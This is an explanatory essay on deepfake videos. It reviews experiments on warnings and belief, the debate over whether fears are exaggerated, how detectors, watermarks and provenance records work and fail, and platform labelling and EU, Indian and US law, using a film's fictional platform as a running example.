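News reports can rarely establish whether viewers believed a fake, so researchers test this in experiments. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) recorded 24 people's answers, eye movements and neurophysiological responses as they watched real and fake videos. None of these measures reliably distinguished the real videos from the fakes. Participants judged only about 23% of the fakes of familiar celebrities correctly. They also mistook 28% of genuine clips of less familiar people for fakes, compared with 10% for familiar people. The group was very small, but the higher error rate for genuine clips of less familiar people is worrying for cases like Minab, where few people outside the town know the victims' faces.

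*Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) found that visible or audible errors in a deepfake video made its message less credible. This protection depends on viewers noticing the errors, and it will weaken as generators improve. Warning labels do not fully replace it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February review of research on AI risks, cites a study in which labels raised people's accuracy at recognising AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%.

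Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, studied how people respond to videos they know are fake. Their three experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants. The video in the first two showed a fictional official, John Carter, admitting to taking a bribe. The video in the third showed a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Some participants were first warned that the video was a deepfake, while others in the second experiment saw only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. The table gives the share of participants who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

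| Experiment and video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, deepfake | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% |
| Second, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Second, genuine video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Third, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Third, genuine video | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

In the first two experiments, another group watched a version with noise covering the confession, and only 10% to 12% judged Carter guilty from it. With that group as the baseline, the specific warning removed only slightly more than half of the deepfake's influence in the second experiment. Some participants may have disbelieved the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who accepted that the video was fake. In the first experiment, 54% of them still relied on it to judge Carter guilty.

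The researchers used genuine videos to test the liar's dividend, the benefit of calling real evidence fake. When they falsely labelled Carter's real confession a deepfake, the share of participants who judged him guilty based on it fell by 24 percentage points. But in the third experiment, the same false label had no statistically significant effect on guilt ratings. Most people in both experiments still believed what they saw.

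A larger follow-up used an accusation, which is closer to the film. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) reported two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Everyone read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched an AI-made witness name a local politician as the driver. A deepfake warning lowered viewers' belief in the politician's guilt, but they still believed it much more than people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, some participants were also told that the witness had convictions for fraud. Together, the warning and the fraud convictions removed only about half of the video's effect.

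Spearing and colleagues suggest that a correction leaves a gap in the story. Viewers who learn that the video is fake no longer know who drove the car, and they may go back to the accusation because they have no better explanation. If that is right, officials who debunk a fake atrocity would do well to say what really happened.

These experiments have limits. The people in the videos were fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky admit that participants may have treated the confession as part of a story they were supposed to judge. The two papers also share authors and methods, so the second is not an independent check on the first. The results may overstate how well warnings work, because participants in the larger study had to look at the warning for at least five seconds, while a social media user can miss a small label. Most importantly, answering "maybe yes" to a question about guilt is very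 different from joining a mob.

### Violence that needed no AI

Myanmar remains the best evidence that online falsehoods contribute to killing. Chow cites Amnesty International's finding that Meta, Facebook's owner, had "substantially contributed" to human rights violations against the country's mostly Muslim Rohingya minority. Meta distributed content made by other people, so the finding is more relevant to Venis's platform than to his video tools.

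In a smaller case in August 2024, members of the Hindu Raksha Dal destroyed the homes of Muslims in Ghaziabad, in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, and accused them of being "Bangladeshi infiltrators". The attack followed reports of violence against Hindus in Bangladesh after the upheaval there that month. The victims were Indian, and police said the accusation was false. The Quint cites the attack as a reason to fear what Veo 3's temple video could do.

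The attack supports two of the film's claims. A false belief about a minority led to violence, and an official denial did not protect the victims. But news from another country, a group already willing to act and Muslim families living nearby were enough to cause the attack without a video of the victims doing anything. A deepfake might have brought more attackers or spread the violence to more towns. It might also have made no difference, because the existing hatred was enough to cause violence.

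### Are the fears overstated?

In *Don't Panic Yet*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that fears about AI's effect on elections are exaggerated. They attribute the alarm partly to genuine concern, and also to media competition for attention and political opportunism. They think the alarm itself can distract people from other harms of AI, produce bad policy and reduce trust in democracy.

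The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence for this position. Only around 1% of the content that social media users or moderators flag as misleading is AI-generated, and AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own systems found little evidence that people widely shared the output. The report also gives reasons why persuasion should be harder outside the laboratory. Getting content in front of people often costs more than making it, and people have more to lose from a wrong belief in real life than in a survey.

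Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that people mostly accept falsehoods that suit what they already think, so additional fakes compete for the same partisans and convert few opponents. They point out that similar predictions failed after the arrival of OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. As early as 1912, American legislators considered banning the editing of photographs without the subject's consent.

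The 2024 elections are a weak guide to the effects of better tools such as Veo 3, which did not exist then. That October, Public Knowledge's *So Far, the Biggest Threat to Election Integrity in 2024 Isn’t Deepfakes* said that the expected harm had not arrived but still might. The 1% figure is also limited, because it appeared before the Iran war and covers only content that somebody flagged. The war also weakened the argument about distribution, because fakes reached enormous audiences when platforms rewarded their makers for views.

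Elections are also the wrong test for a film about massacres. A fake usually has to persuade thousands of undecided or opposing voters to change a national result, but it can cause violence by provoking far fewer people, who may already agree with it. Suppose ten million people watch a fake atrocity and one in 100,000 is willing to attack somebody over it. Those 100 people would almost never change a national result, but they would be enough for a mob if they lived in the same district. The demand argument is therefore reassuring about elections but much less so about places like Ghaziabad, where the people most ready to believe a fake are also the most dangerous.

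The sceptics still have a strong point. By the end of 2026, AI fakes had circulated through several wars and drawn hundreds of millions of views, yet the clearest cases of online falsehoods leading to mass violence still did not involve AI. To establish that an AI fake had caused such violence, investigators would have to trace an attack to a particular fake and show that the attackers would not have acted on an ordinary rumour. The second step is very difficult because rumours are usually already widespread in the places where a fake is most likely to start a riot.

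## Real detection tools and who controls them

No company has anything as good as Bilter. The Quint's fact-checker pointed this out soon after the premiere, adding that no tool consistently distinguishes real visuals from AI-made ones. Several detectors, for example, missed a fake clip of a sleeping man escaping a lion. But parts of Bilter do exist, and some work very well on the kinds of files that suit them.

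### How the tools work

Developers build a detector by training a neural network on large collections of genuine and AI-made files until it can tell them apart. The network learns statistical traces, such as noise patterns or odd relations between neighbouring pixels, and gives each new file a score. Whoever runs the detector then picks a threshold above which a file counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but wrongly flags more genuine files (false positives).

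*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes this method as brittle. The traces come from particular generators, so the next generator may not leave them. Someone who wants to hide a fake can also blur it slightly or add random noise.

A watermark is a hidden signal that the generator's maker puts into the output on purpose, so detecting it doesn't depend on accidental traces. The maker uses a secret key to place the signal and a matching decoder to find it. In a method called Stable Signature, developers adjust an image generator so that every picture it makes contains the same string of ones and zeros. If the string has 48 digits, and each digit read from an unmarked picture is as random as a coin toss, only about one unmarked picture in 600,000 will match at least 40 digits. The decoder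 can therefore tolerate eight damaged digits and still almost never flag a genuine picture.

The best-known watermark is Google's SynthID, which is embedded in the pixels of images and video and in the frequencies of sound. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports Google's own tests of a version for partners. That version recognised 99.72% of marked images after the most damaging edits in the test, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The next best method recognised 83.37%.

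Those figures apply only to images that carry the mark. Google opened its SynthID checking website to everyone on 6 October 2026 and states there that the site is "not a general AI detector". The site recognises output from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. A fake from any other generator gets the same result as a genuine video, "watermark not detected".

People can also remove watermarks. The EBU (2026) found that Google's detector missed an AI-made image after somebody photographed it on a screen. Fritz finds it hard to imagine a watermark that would fully survive a second AI model redrawing the picture. He also describes how an attacker can forge a watermark on content that the generator never made. A militia could do this to a real video of its own killings, then invite people to check the video so that they conclude it is fake.

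A provenance record is signed data attached to a file to describe how someone made and edited it. The software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and stores it with details such as the name of the AI model or camera. The company then signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since. Most large companies use a standard called C2PA, named after the industry coalition that wrote it.

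A C2PA signature does not prove that the details in a file's record are true, because the standard doesn't require anyone to verify them before signing. Cropping or compressing the file can break the signature, and many platforms strip the record on upload to save space or protect privacy. A missing record is weak evidence that footage is fake, since most genuine footage has never had one.

OpenAI uses both provenance records and watermarks because the records hold more information and the watermarks are more likely to survive a screenshot, according to InfoQ (2026). Together they work well for identifying the output of companies that cooperate, but they don't help with a generator whose owner uses neither.

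This suggests that the film gives the detector to the wrong man. Venis controls the generator, so he could have watermarked every video it made and had Traam check for the watermark whenever someone posted a video. Jeff would have had to rely on statistical traces left by a generator released that weekend. Venis's watermark would not have caught fakes made with other companies' tools, but it would have identified many of the videos that came from his own launch.

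### What independent tests have found

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), the usual baseline for detectors, describes a collection of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, in 52 languages. The researchers scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. A perfect detector scores 100 and guessing scores 50. Compared with older academic tests, the AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, which left many of them close to guessing. Commercial products did better than the open-source detectors but worse than human forensic analysts, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that none of the products reached 90% accuracy.

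*DF26* (September 2026), a newer test, found equally poor results when existing detectors were tried on videos from generators they had not seen before. Two detectors that analyse changes over time scored 49.8 and 63.1, down from 94.3 and 92.3 on an earlier collection. With open-source generators, both people and detectors had more trouble with videos made from a still image than with videos made from a written request. This is bad news for the film's scenario, because a still image is the obvious starting point for a user who wants to put a neighbour's face into an atrocity.

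Developers can report high scores honestly and still have a product that fails in use. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress in detection to shortcuts. If most of the genuine clips in a test came from one camera, for example, a detector could score well by recognising that camera.

False positives matter as much as missed fakes. During the Iran war, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran 15 genuine war photographs through five commercial detectors for *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026). Overall, the tools misidentified the photographs as AI-made 13.33% of the time. ScamAI got six of the 15 wrong, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes.

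The NewsGuard team then used AI to change the meaning of the same photographs, such as by adding smoke over a nuclear site. Hive and Sightengine now performed worst, with Sightengine recognising only five of the 15 altered pictures. AI or Not recognised all 15. The tools disagreed on 35 of 45 images, a set that included some with only light touch-ups. Fifteen photographs are too few to rank the companies, but chance alone can't explain this much disagreement.

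The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reported more reassuring results for genuine images, which detectors judged better than fakes, but most of the tools missed AI edits to real pictures. The choice of photographs may partly explain the difference in results for genuine images. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can cause false positives, and that news images from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. Detectors may therefore be least reliable on conflict images, which people most need to check.

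One such error occurred during the war, when Benjamin Netanyahu posted a genuine video of himself in a café after rumours that he was dead. Hive's detector gave it a 96.9% probability of being AI-made, apparently because a filter or light edit had blurred the background. Social media users then cited the score as proof of his death. The score supported the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real footage as fake, better than a bare denial could have.

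### The same errors at Traam's scale

Suppose, for illustration, that Traam's users publish four billion posts a day, 1% of them fake, and that a detector correctly classifies 99% of both fake and genuine posts. It would catch 39.6 million of the 40 million fakes. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the 3.96 billion genuine posts, which is another 39.6 million, so half of its flags would be wrong.

The next table keeps the same volume of posts and assumes that the detector catches 99% of fakes. Only the false positive rate changes.

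| Genuine posts wrongly flagged | Number per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.96 million | 91% |
| 1% | 39.6 million | 50% |
| 13.33%, the rate in NewsGuard's test | 528 million | 7% |

NewsGuard's rate comes from difficult war photographs, so a real platform would probably do better on everyday pictures. The table still shows why the false positive rate deserves more attention than the advertised accuracy.

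Human reviewers could not easily correct the mistakes. At 30 seconds per item, checking the 79.2 million flags in the middle row would take 660,000 hours of work a day, or 82,500 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewers would also have very little time to establish what happened in a village on another continent. Traam could limit the work by checking only posts that are spreading quickly or that accuse someone of violence, but it would then miss fakes that accuse nobody directly and circulate only in small local groups.

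### Companies that buy, drop or sell protection

Unlike Venis and Jeff, who each own only one of the two, real companies often own both a platform and a detector, and they have made decisions about protection for various commercial and political reasons.

The nearest parallel to Venis's bid for Bilter is Twitter's purchase of the London start-up Fabula AI in June 2019. Fabula's software looked for false stories by analysing how they spread between users, so it did not need to recognise a particular generator. Parag Agrawal, then Twitter's technology chief, said the purchase would help improve the health of conversation on the platform. An obvious objection to such deals is that they put an independent detector inside the company whose posts it is meant to judge. Fabula's method also had a weakness in emergencies, because a story has to spread before anyone can analyse its spread.

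Meta moved in the other direction in January 2025, the month Armstrong began his script. Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would replace its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. He said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and that Meta's filters had removed too much legitimate speech. He accepted that looser filters would miss more harmful material in return for taking down fewer innocent people's posts. This is the trade-off in the table above, and a company can reasonably worry about millions of wrongful removals. Fact-checkers replied that they had never removed anything, because Meta alone decided what to do with the posts they checked. Other critics saw the change as an attempt to please Donald Trump, who took office 13 days later.

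X faced a more direct test of whether a platform would restrict its own generator. In early January 2026, users of its chatbot, Grok, were making sexualised images of real women, and in some cases children, without their consent. On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation and editing on the platform to paying subscribers, saying this would make it easier to hold lawbreakers accountable. The British prime minister's office objected that X had simply turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. Both claims can be true, since a payment card helps to identify an abuser and also brings in money. Days later X announced that it would block all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. X gave way to public pressure within two weeks, whereas Venis, in the film, does not give way even to a president.

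By the summer of 2026, Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, offered the public both AI generators and tools for recognising their output. The EBU's review found gaps in each tool. OpenAI's could not check video. Meta's missed some of the company's own images after they were cropped, as Reuters had found in July. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

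Nvidia, which makes AI chips and models, has a product closer to Bilter. Its Synthetic Video Detector looks for the statistical traces that a wide range of generators leave in videos, and Nvidia aims it at broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators. The public can try only a demonstration version, and the EBU got mixed results with it.

Google has also let competitors use its watermark, which Jeff never considers doing with Bilter. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners and says the aim is "to promote trust across platforms". But Google still sets the terms for its public checking site, and they ban bulk checking by software, so an outside group could not use the site to monitor a whole platform during a riot.

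### Do platforms use the marks?

A watermark or provenance record helps ordinary users only if the platform reads it and shows them a label. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms do this in October 2025, with 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Only 169 received a correct label. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Companies that commented privately called labelling a work in progress, while the digital forensics researcher Hany Farid said it was "not the highest priority for platforms".

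Results improved by March 2026, when Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled just 15 of 105 images. The test was easier than real life because nobody was using an obscure generator to avoid detection. IPTC (2026), the news industry body that maintains standards for photo data, highlighted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools. This suggests that technology alone doesn't explain the failures elsewhere.

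Advertisers rarely disclose AI use themselves. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports a study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Resemble AI, which carried out the study, sells detection software and so benefits when undisclosed AI looks common. Some of the 3,379 flags may also be false positives, but even if half were, almost none of the remaining files would have carried a disclosure.

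### What the law requires

The European Union has the broadest rules. The transparency duties in its AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) that providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as AI-made. A large company that fails to do so risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The methods must be robust only as far as is "technically feasible", so watermarks need not be perfect.

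On the same day in December, the EU also banned AI systems that are meant to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. The maximum fine for this is higher, at €35 million or 7% of turnover. X had tried to limit the same abuse with a subscription.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet the transparency duties. Companies that don't sign it must show regulators that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standards, so companies need to combine several. Google signed but warned that more complexity in an unsettled technical field could harm European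 competitiveness. Meta made a similar argument, according to PPC Land. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law on AI transparency, told Indicator after the March audit that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

Rules India amended in February 2026 require services that let people make realistic synthetic content to label it clearly and, where technically feasible, attach lasting identifying data. Large social media platforms must also ask users whether a post is AI-made and use technical measures to check the answer. Platforms must remove unlawful material within three hours of an order from a court or the government, which is quick for an official process but long enough for a mob to gather.

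In the United States, individual states impose the main labelling duties. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and requires generative AI providers with at least a million users to offer a public detection tool for their own content. New York requires disclosure in some advertisements (Rijo, 2026, *AI disclosure label*), and other states have laws on election deepfakes. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request, but it would not cover a deepfake of a massacre.

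Early compliance was poor. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked at 13 AI companies large enough for California's law to cover. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the available detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator.

The EU's AI Act would have required Traam to mark the output of its video tools, whether or not Venis bought Bilter. The Act also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a Traam user who faked a neighbour's crime out of hatred would probably not have to disclose the fake. The marking rule would not require Venis to take the tools down, even after the killing had started.
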